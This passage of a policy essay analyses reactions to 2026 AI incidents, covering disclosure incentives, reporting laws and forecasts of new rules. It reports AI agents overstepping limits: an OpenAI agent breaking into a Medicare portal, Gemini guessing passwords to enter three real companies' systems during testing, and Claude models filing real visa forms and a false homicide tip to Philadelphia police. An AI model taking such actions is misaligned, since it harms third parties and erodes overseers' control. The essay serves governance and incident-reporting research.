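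The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 was much more serious. A tsunami led to meltdowns in three Japanese reactors, and the evacuation contributed to many deaths. A survey in 47 countries by the polling network WIN-Gallup International found that support for nuclear energy had dropped from 57% to 49% worldwide, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. But the survey took place after the disaster, so the "before" figures rely on people's memories of their earlier views. Such memories are unreliable, especially when people know that opinion is supposed to have changed.

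Pew's surveys did not have this problem. In October 2010, 47% of Americans favoured greater use of nuclear power. That share fell to 39% shortly after the disaster and was back up to 44% a year later. But in Japan, the share of people who wanted to reduce the use of nuclear power rose from 44% in the spring of 2011 to 70% a year later. Japanese people had lived with evacuations, contaminated food and reactor shutdowns in the meantime, while for most Americans the disaster had been a distant news story.

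The Hugging Face attack was closer to the American experience of Fukushima, since it disrupted hardly anyone's life. Fukushima's three reactor meltdowns, covered on live television, moved American opinion by eight points, so a change of two or three points after a computer break-in would not be surprising. A change of eight points would be about four times the standard error in polls like those of Reuters/Ipsos, so these polls would almost certainly have detected it if they had included the right question before and after the disclosure. If opinion about AI recovers as slowly as opinion about nuclear power did in 1979, most of any large jump in July should still have been visible in Quinnipiac's September poll, about ten weeks after the disclosure.

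## How the expected reaction affects what companies disclose

A train derailment has witnesses, but when an AI agent reads files on another organisation's server, the agent's developer may be the only one who knows. If the developer expects a public reaction far larger than the harm, it has a reason to delay disclosing the incident, or to describe it so blandly that few people notice. The public may therefore hear about fewer incidents if it reacts strongly to them.

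### When silence pays

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $R$ in lost sales, legal bills and new restrictions. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability $p$ that somebody else exposes the incident. The company then pays $R$ anyway, plus an extra cost $D$ for having hidden it. Disclosure is cheaper when

$$R<p(R+D),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{R}{R+D}$$

Suppose the public reaction to an incident would cost a company $10 million ($R$), and being caught hiding it would add another $10 million ($D$). The company should disclose if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the public becomes more afraid of AI and $R$ rises to $40 million, the chance has to be above 80%. Anger about an incident therefore makes silence more attractive. Anger about a cover-up has the opposite effect, so if $R$ and $D$ both double, the threshold doesn't change.

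Real companies are a little less calculating than this. Employees may feel they owe the victim a warning, and a company that sells software to governments may care more about being trusted than about a week of bad press. Companies may also underestimate the chance of exposure. Hugging Face's investigators had found traces that pointed to OpenAI before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and an outside tester or an unhappy employee can also talk to a journalist.

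Some delays have innocent causes. Engineers need time to work out what a model did, and publicly naming a vulnerable system before it is fixed can attract other intruders. No public evidence shows that fear of the reaction delayed any of the disclosures in autumn 2026. Companies had an incentive to delay, but slow procedures and poor monitoring could also explain the timing.

### A bug report to Medicare

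In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files but, according to OpenAI, no personal health records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The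 prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

In its email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" and had read some internal files. This was accurate, but volunteers who find bugs send agencies very similar messages, so it is easy to see why nobody treated the email as news that an American company's AI had broken into a government system.

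The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response, and promised money for Australian cyber defences. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, adds that Kwon supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

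It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the delay, because Australians learned of the break-in and the delay at the same time. Australians treasure Medicare, so the story might have led the news even if OpenAI had called in August. But an early call would have removed Albanese's main complaint against the company.

The government caused some of the delay. The released messages also show that officials, like OpenAI, cared about the timing of the news and worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

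The best argument for telling a victim quickly is that others could exploit the same weakness in the meantime, a risk that has little to do with public opinion. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that its portal had a real weakness. Anyone else who found it could have used it during the 29 days that OpenAI knew and said nothing.

### Google waits for a phone call

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during a hacking exercise run by the outside testing firm Irregular. The exercise's fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, and the test was accidentally connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real.

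Irregular says it notified the developers involved in late July and that the same security issues were behind similar incidents with other companies' models. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and Meta followed about a week later. Google confirmed its cases on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure, and only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Since the underlying fault was much the same, the difference in timing seems to be mostly due to the companies' own choices.

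Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), citing The Verge and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google called the incident a case of "mistaken identity" and said it therefore had no misalignment to disclose. The distinction matters because a model that stops when it discovers its mistake is much less worrying than hundreds of agents that recognise an attack as unethical and carry on.

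A company's decision not to classify an incident as misalignment is a poor reason for not disclosing it. The model still broke into other companies' systems, whatever it believed, and the incident was evidence that a test environment had failed at another major developer, at least the third. If a company discloses only what it classifies as misalignment, it also controls which incidents the public learns about.

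Google says it contacted the three companies but has not said when. The delay drew unfriendly coverage, such as TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026), but the reaction was much milder than in Australia. Google's victims were private companies that nobody has publicly named, and no prime minister spoke on their behalf.

### Visa forms and a murder tip

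At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would have told the government about any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". By then Anthropic had known for at least six days that its models had misused American government websites. It contacted the State Department two days after the hearing.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

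Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police department's form to report seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

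The Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection. Anthropic found the tip in late September, about ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. A strict reporting deadline would have saved a week or so, whereas better monitoring could have saved two months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described the impact as minimal and did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic said that they had asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The police and the State Department identified themselves anyway. The White House's new AI task force described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" normally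 implies an intention to deceive, which makes it a strong word for a model that used the real form because the practice one was broken, though it fits the murder tip better.

### What the reporting laws cover

A legal duty to report would leave companies less room to base disclosure on the likely reaction. But no US federal law clearly requires them to report this kind of incident, as Fischer and Presta point out, so reporting duties come mainly from the states.

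California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours.

That definition matters more than the deadline. Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, so they don't meet SB 53's injury requirement for loss of control. The law's provision on models that deceive their developers probably doesn't apply either, because the model in Philadelphia deceived the police and there is no sign that it was trying to deceive Anthropic.

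If the Medicare break-in had qualified, a 15-day reporting deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. But under California's law the report would have gone to a state office, which might not have passed it on to the Australian government.

Deadlines that start at discovery also let a company avoid reporting incidents by never looking through its old logs. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it went back through what it described as billions of runs. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents, or by being more lenient when a company finds and reports an incident itself.

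The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. Reading non-public statistics or filing incomplete visa forms probably does not meet the act's definition, though the Commission's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches would cover the Medicare and Gemini cases more easily. Because the definition is uncertain, a cautious company may report anyway, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, while a company that fears the publicity can find a respectable legal argument for staying silent.

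One argument for high reporting thresholds is that officials could easily miss a serious incident among many minor reports. If an agent submitted a form it should have left alone in one test run out of a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 such reports.

### Washington demands immediate disclosure

The visa applications did no known damage, but the US government responded unusually fast. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as saying that this was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over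 AI companies.

The speed probably had several causes. The government's own systems were involved this time, and similar stories had been appearing for months. The task force was also new and had not yet acted, so the visa case was an obvious place to start.

The demand was much weaker than it sounded. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not identify any penalty for companies that failed to comply, and it did not define an incident. But the task force did warn companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", which implies harsher consequences for concealment. This kind of anger encourages disclosure if companies believe the threat.

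In mid-October the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. A day later three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and computer security published voluntary guidance. Hoefer describes its two main definitions:

- A *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits or oversight that its operator put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
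- A *control near miss* is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving, that does not count as a control incident, although it may be an ordinary security incident. Under the guidance, companies should also keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and should find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

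These definitions are far broader than California's because they don't depend on injury, but people could still argue over whether an action was uninstructed. The Medicare agent was asked to research spending, and breaking into a server went well beyond that. Gemini was asked to hack a company with a particular name and did so, which makes its actions harder to call uninstructed.

| Case | From the company's discovery to notice | Reportable under state laws? | Serious incident under the AI Act? | Control incident under federal guidance? |
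|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 29 days to the agency | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably |
| Gemini intrusions | About seven weeks to the public | Probably not | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Visa applications | One to two weeks to the State Department | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Murder tip | About a week or two to the police | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the murder tip counts as a near miss. Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so the model may not have broken any limit. But a false witness statement that reached a detective might have sent police to an innocent person's home, and a definition based on the operator's instructions can miss that kind of danger if the instructions were carelessly written.

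### Protecting candid reports

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which warnings its engineers ignored. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find these details just as useful. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

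Legal protection lowers the cost of disclosure, and a penalty for late reports raises the cost of silence. In the earlier calculation, if protection cuts $R$ from $10 million to $5 million and a penalty raises $D$ from $10 million to $20 million, the company should disclose when the chance of exposure is above 20%, instead of 50%.

One objection is that such protection can shield negligence. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, an admission by OpenAI that its staff had let the test continue after an alert would be among Hugging Face's best evidence. A law that kept the admission out of court might save OpenAI from paying for a failure that its staff had a chance to prevent.

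One compromise would keep a company's written analysis from being used in court but still let the court demand the original logs and emails. Legislators could also withdraw this protection from companies that report late, leave out important facts or repeat the same failure. The compromise would work only if the logs survive, so the federal guidance on keeping them matters here too.

American aviation has a similar bargain. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The programme excludes accidents and crimes. AI companies would be harder to protect in this way. Only a handful build the most advanced models, so a report might be easy to trace even with the name removed.

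Another drawback of confidentiality is that the public would not hear about most incidents. That may be acceptable for a near miss inside a company's own network, where officials and other developers can learn from the report without a public row. It is much harder to justify when a model has entered someone else's system. At least the victim needs to know immediately, since it may have a vulnerability to fix.

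## Which kinds of AI incident would provoke an outsized response

Companies will keep some AI incidents quiet, and the public will forget most of the others within days. It is hard to predict which of the rest will change the law, because the evidence is limited to a few famous cases and some polls. Forecasters can still define the outcome in advance and give probabilities, so that others can later see where the forecast went wrong.

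### What would count as a response

The forecast here covers only whether, within twelve months of an incident becoming public, a national government or the European Union adopts a binding rule that applies to more than one company and officials cite the incident as a reason for it.

The orders to American pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline attack meet this definition. Italy's order against ChatGPT doesn't, because it bound only OpenAI, and the White House accord doesn't, because it is voluntary. The American rule on emergency planning after Three Mile Island doesn't either, because it took 17 months. Excluding that rule is a weakness of the definition, but a longer deadline would make it harder to attribute a rule to an incident. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline is 21 July 2027.

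People who write forecasting questions face the same choices. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would regulate AI before 2026, and counted only a bill that passed both chambers and became law. A similar question about 2026 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, excluded state laws and orders against single companies, citing an export-control order that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. A strict definition can exclude a forceful government action.

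A binding rule is also an imperfect sign of an outsized response. It is a reasonable test for most non-lethal incidents, because so few of them lead to binding rules. But fabricated sexual images of children do such serious harm that many people would call a new law proportionate.

### Eight conditions for a warning to work

Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence have drawn up eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action:

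1. *Likely*: the event has a realistic chance of happening.
2. *Timely*: it happens early enough for a response to prevent something worse.
3. *Visceral*: it makes a strong impression.
4. *Sudden*: people experience it as a single moment and don't gradually get used to it.
5. *Unexpected*: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
6. *Attributed to AI*: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
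7. *Causing backlash*: it turns people against AI development instead of making them want more of it.
8. *Response available*: a suitable policy is ready and has well-placed supporters.

The eight conditions are hard to meet together. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one independently, it would have only about a 17% chance of meeting them all. The campaigners think it quite plausible that no event will ever lead to the response they want. But an event could fail several of the conditions and still lead to a binding rule on reporting incidents, which is a much smaller goal than a halt. Italy acted after the ChatGPT leak, for example, even though the leak was neither visceral nor especially surprising.

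Surprise has the best support from other research. Slovic found that unfamiliar hazards have more signal value, and among the older events, novelty was a better guide than visibility to which ones changed policy. The evidence on visceral events is mixed. The AI incidents that brought fast action were easy to picture, but so was the cloud over East Palestine, which did not bring fast action. Suddenness fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but O'Donovan's research on accumulated experience counts against suddenness as a factor.

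Attribution seems to matter a great deal, but mainly when the company's own product appears to have done the harm.

A frightening incident could make companies speed up rather than slow down, as Sputnik led the United States to speed up its space program. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster harms the winner and the loser equally. A warning that makes disaster look worse therefore makes winning and losing look worse by the same amount, so the pressure to win stays the same.

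The warning can even speed up the race if a company trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose the company puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival does. After an incident, it raises its estimate of the harm from a disaster from 100 units to 200. Its expected harm rises by 10 units if it wins and by 20 if it loses, so it now has more reason to win. According to the model, a warning shot slows the race only if it is severe enough to change the companies' incentives, for example by leading governments to impose liability. The argument leaves out that real companies also care about their reputations and employees, but it is still a good reason to judge an incident's effect by binding rules rather than by how alarmed company leaders sound.

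The last condition, an available response, is only partly right. A finished proposal helps, but in the past cases existing legal power to act helped more. American legislators now have plenty of proposals. An essay in Fortune (2026) by an advocate of AI safety laws describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the summer after publishing a discussion draft. It would set federal rules on transparency, oversight and incident reporting for the most advanced models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce another safety bill within a week.

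Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance for action before the midterm elections as essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. Congress lacked time and votes more than ideas. Senator Josh Hawley still sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack while planning a subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

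The list also leaves out who gets hurt and whether anyone hid the incident. Both seemed to matter in earlier cases, such as the Grok images and the Medicare break-in.

### Six kinds of incident

The table scores six kinds of non-lethal incident on the features with the most support. The last column gives the chance of a binding national rule within twelve months, assuming the incident gets national coverage and officials clearly attribute it to AI. These percentages are judgements based on the past cases, and a reasonable person could halve or double any of them.

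| Incident | Easy to picture? | New? | AI company blamed? | Body with power to act? | Most likely place | Chance of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into a public service | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Australia | 15% |
| Outage of power, water or payments | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, except for water | United States | 20% |
| Fabricated sexual images of children | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Britain | 30% |
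| Fake that disrupts an election | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Brazil | 15% |
| System wrongly cuts off benefits | Partly | No | No | Partly | Netherlands | 5% |
| Foiled attempt at a biological weapon | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | United States | 10% |

If an AI agent broke into a hospital network or a welfare agency, the most likely new rule would require AI companies to tell the victim quickly. Australia is the most likely country to adopt one. Its politicians have already dealt with the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer has told them that he supports mandatory reporting. Australian law also already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours, so legislators would only have to extend a familiar duty to AI companies.

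The same idea has supporters in Washington. At an event on the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said companies' voluntary reports were insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting. The reaction would be weaker if the company phoned promptly, or if the agency was found to have ignored a well-known flaw in its own software.

An outage that left a city without electricity, water or card payments for a day would endanger far more people than a break-in. Regulators would probably order operators to keep manual controls and to limit what AI agents can change. This response is most likely in the United States, where officials treat infrastructure as a national security issue, as they did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Water is an exception, because when the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check water utilities' computer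 security, several states and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months.

The main obstacle to an outsized response is the time it takes to establish the cause. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and weeks later nobody had confirmed whether the attackers had used AI. If investigators eventually blame a foreign government, the public will probably direct its anger there. Any rule would also bind the utilities more than the company that built the model.

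Fabricated sexual images of children get the highest score even though they are no longer new. Almost no politician will defend the people who make them, and regulators in many countries already have powers over the platforms that spread them. Britain is the most likely country to respond this way. Its government announced plans in 2025 to criminalise possession of AI tools designed to produce such images, and it brought a related offence into force soon after the Grok affair. The US Congress may act on deepfakes too. In February 2026, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave restrictions on deepfakes of real people a 71% chance of passing by January 2027, compared with 26% for restrictions on the largest models. The market was lightly traded, so only the gap between the figures is very informative.

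Existing law could weaken the response. In September, the AI Incident Database added the case of a man in Vero Beach, Florida, whom police arrested on suspicion of making explicit AI images of women. An arrest satisfies many people without requiring a new law. As governments ban more of this conduct, the next scandal becomes more likely to lead to prosecutions than to legislation. If the model involved were freely downloadable, regulators would also have no obvious company to regulate.

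An election fake could be a recording of a candidate admitting to fraud, released the night before the vote. Officials might respond by requiring labels, banning such material near election day or ordering platforms to remove it within hours. Such a response is most likely in Brazil, where the electoral court writes many of the campaign rules itself and banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024 without waiting for Congress. But the court usually writes such rules before an election, and Brazil voted in October 2026, so the response to a fake that appeared in 2027 might have to wait. The reaction would be weaker if the candidate it helped won and controlled the government, or if nobody could show that the fake had changed any votes. In the United States, strong protection of political speech would also be an obstacle.

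A system that wrongly cuts people off from benefits can do more lasting harm than any of the others and still provoke the slowest reaction. The victims find out separately, by letter, and many are poor or ashamed. The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using software that scored claims for risk. It took years for this to become a national scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to expose it.

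The Netherlands is still the most likely place for a fast response, because the memory is fresh and a Dutch court has already stopped one government fraud detection system. Even there, the first steps would probably be compensation and an inquiry, neither of which counts as a rule. Ministers would be regulating their own departments, and they could call the failure a policy mistake instead of an AI incident. Such an incident might also lead to deaths. An Australian royal commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving automated demands to repay benefits.

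Few things frighten people as much as biological weapons, but a foiled AI-assisted plot to use one would harm nobody. People might conclude that the safeguards work, especially if an AI company had noticed the plot and called the police. The most likely new rule would require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which would affect them more than AI developers. Members of Congress have proposed this since at least 2023, so the United States is the most likely country to adopt it. The reaction would be weaker if prosecutors withheld the details until a trial a year later, or if experts told reporters that the plotter could have found the same instructions in a textbook.

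### From one incident to twenty

Most incidents never reach the point at which the percentages in the table apply. Suppose an incident has a 50% chance of getting national coverage. If it does, there is a 60% chance that officials will clearly attribute it to AI, and after that a 15% chance of a binding rule. The last figure is close to the table's average, but all three are illustrative. The chance that the incident leads to a rule is

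$$0.5\times 0.6\times 0.15=0.045$$

or 4.5%. Now suppose there are twenty such incidents, and that what happens after one doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one of them leads to a rule is

$$1-(1-0.045)^{20}\approx 0.60$$

A forecaster could therefore bet against every one of the twenty incidents and still expect a new rule.

The 60% depends on treating the incidents as independent, which they are not. They all meet the same governments and the same public mood. Suppose there is an even chance that politicians are receptive, in which case each incident has an 8% chance of leading to a rule, or hostile, in which case it has a 1% chance. The average is still 4.5%, but the chance of at least one rule falls to

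$$\frac{(1-0.92^{20})+(1-0.99^{20})}{2}\approx 0.50$$

Incidents also come in clusters, like the break-ins that AI companies disclosed after the Hugging Face attack. If twenty incidents form five clusters, and each cluster is only as likely as a single incident to lead to a rule, the chance of at least one rule falls to about 21%. That is probably too low, because a cluster can make a problem look industry-wide.

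The steps within one incident are not independent either. Journalists are more likely to cover an incident if AI's role is already obvious, so attribution should be more common among covered incidents than among all incidents. Using the attribution rate for all incidents in the second step would make the result too low.

### Why databases give poor base rates

A forecaster would normally replace such guesses with a base rate, the share of similar past incidents that led to a rule. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. The study took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases and used language models to extract and classify the responses each article reported.

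In the OECD's database, a government or regulator acted in 1,209 of the 4,548 entries with a reported response, or 27%. In a second database, AIAAIC, the figure was 251 of 1,218, or 21%. Both shares fall to about 17% if entries in which the model found no response are included.

Even 17% is much too high an estimate of the chance of a binding rule. The category includes investigations and fines against single companies, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether officials did what they announced. Many incidents also enter a database because an official has already reacted to them. In September, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database came from a prosecutor's press release about a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. The database might not have recorded the case if prosecutors had ignored it.

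The dates can also be misleading. That same month, the database added a similar case from Kansas, based on a 2022 news report. Anyone counting new entries would have seen an increase that had nothing to do with recent events.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them and how readily journalists report their failures. They tested whether statistics could separate these factors for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. The AI Incident Database had 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles over more than ten years, with none in most months. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event.

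When the months were sorted into phases of low and high risk using each source separately, agreement between the two results was only 0.062, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A forecaster who relied only on the database would have known almost nothing about when the cars were becoming more dangerous. Experts who looked at the same data recognised some of the turning points that the statistics missed, so the databases still have some use.

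Databases can also create attention themselves. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud a "default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran a story whose headline attributed the claim to a study. This is a small example of social amplification, and the extra attention probably leads people to report more cases, which raises the next count.

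Coverage is uneven across subjects too. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language news articles published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Broad harms to society came up most often, followed by harms to legal rights. Threats to human existence came second to last, ahead of environmental damage. The mix also varied with the outlet's political leaning. These differences suggest that a single 50% chance of national coverage is too simple, though the data end well before the Hugging Face attack, which gave journalists a concrete reason to write about loss of control.

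### When incidents repeat

Repeated incidents can make the public either more or less tolerant. Familiarity may have weakened the reaction to the Equifax theft, whereas months of similar stories probably intensified the White House's reaction to Anthropic's visa applications.

People may react more strongly to a failure if they think somebody promised to prevent it. Nobody promised to abolish data theft, so people treat it as an ordinary crime, like burglary. But the White House accord commits six companies to prevent their models from hacking in unintended ways, so the next break-in by one of those models would look like a broken promise. If people do react this way, the accord may have made a strong reaction more likely, even though it is not binding.

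Deepfakes are a warning that a single decisive event may not come. After adjusting for public attention and the spread of the software, Abraham and colleagues found one clear shift, in March 2022, after which the estimated risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months in a row. When a problem gets worse and stays worse, people have a lot of experience of it but no obvious moment to act.

Whether repetition strengthens or dulls reactions may affect when a rule comes more than whether one comes. Suppose the chance that an incident leads to a rule rises evenly from 2% for the first of twenty incidents to 7% for the last. The chance of at least one rule is then about 60%, the same as if the chance per incident fell from 7% to 2%. But a rule comes within the first ten incidents only 28% of the time when the chances rise, compared with 45% when they fall. The overall chance stays the same only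 if the average per incident stays at 4.5%, so it would drop if the public stopped caring altogether.

### What forecasters and experts expect

In December 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* stood at 18%. To count, a single event had to make more than two major AI organisations sharply shift their efforts towards alignment. The events of summer 2026 fit this criterion poorly, because several companies changed their conduct or tone after a series of incidents, and the question excluded the combined effect of smaller events.

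In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2025), another forecasting site, gave a 35% chance that federal safety checks for AI models would become compulsory by January 2029. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of any new federal safety requirement on AI companies in 2026 at 26%. The two figures are compatible because the second question, despite its much shorter deadline, accepted much weaker measures, including a duty to report incidents.

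In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the agents in the July Hugging Face incident had taken any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such news could revive the story and would be far more alarming than stolen credentials, because an agent with the weights might be able to run the model beyond its developer's control.

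The most detailed survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also gave a median of 50% by 2030. Forecasters who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

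Two days after the survey closed, the US government sent Anthropic the June export-control order, which suspended foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the models were already public. A forecaster who understood the politics could therefore still have been wrong because of how the question was worded.

The same survey covered much larger incidents, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, while the general public said 35%. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure. A cyberattack could do that much damage without killing anyone, so outages may deserve more preparation than one would expect from their 20% in the table. Because the public's estimate is lower, such an event would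 also surprise ordinary people more than it would surprise experts.

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, more than 70% called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The first result ranks possible triggers but doesn't estimate how often an accident would lead to change, and many of the experts may have been imagining an accident that kills people.

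Surveys about danger are even less direct evidence. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Experts gave similarly grave warnings before July 2026, but governments mostly kept to voluntary measures.

AI systems might improve these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. An example is "If an AI agent hacks an Australian hospital, will Australia pass a law on AI incidents in 2027?" Nobody can score the answer if no such hack happens.

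Forecasters could get round this by waiting until an incident becomes public and then estimating the chance that a binding rule will follow within twelve months. If they gave a 4.5% chance to each of 300 incidents like the one in the arithmetic example, they would expect 13 or 14 to lead to a rule. If only two did, or as many as forty, that would show the estimate was badly wrong.

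## Whether such reactions improve or distort safety priorities

Counting new rules does not measure whether they make anyone safer. A rule that legislators adopt in anger may prevent the next accident, pull inspectors away from a problem that is hurting more people, or do both.

A reasonable test is whether the response reduces total expected harm compared with what would have happened without it. In symbols, the benefit is

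$$B=\sum_i\left(H_i^{\text{without}}-H_i^{\text{with}}\right)$$

where $H_i$ is the expected harm from risk $i$, without and with the response. The sum includes every risk that the response affects, even those that grow because money and staff have gone elsewhere.

Suppose a regulator has 15 inspectors who check AI systems in hospitals, and each prevents about two deaths a year. After an agent escapes from a test, the regulator moves ten of them to inspect AI companies' test environments. Hospital deaths then rise by 20 a year. If a serious escape would kill 10,000 people, the move must cut the annual chance of one by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an event that has never happened, so two sensible people can make the same calculation and disagree. But they would at least have to state how likely they think a serious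 escape is and what they would give up to prevent it.

On this view, a response is an overreaction if scaling it back would reduce total harm, and an underreaction if expanding it would. Neither depends on how much harm the incident itself did, so a response can be out of proportion to that harm and still be too small for the danger the incident revealed.

### How a response goes wrong

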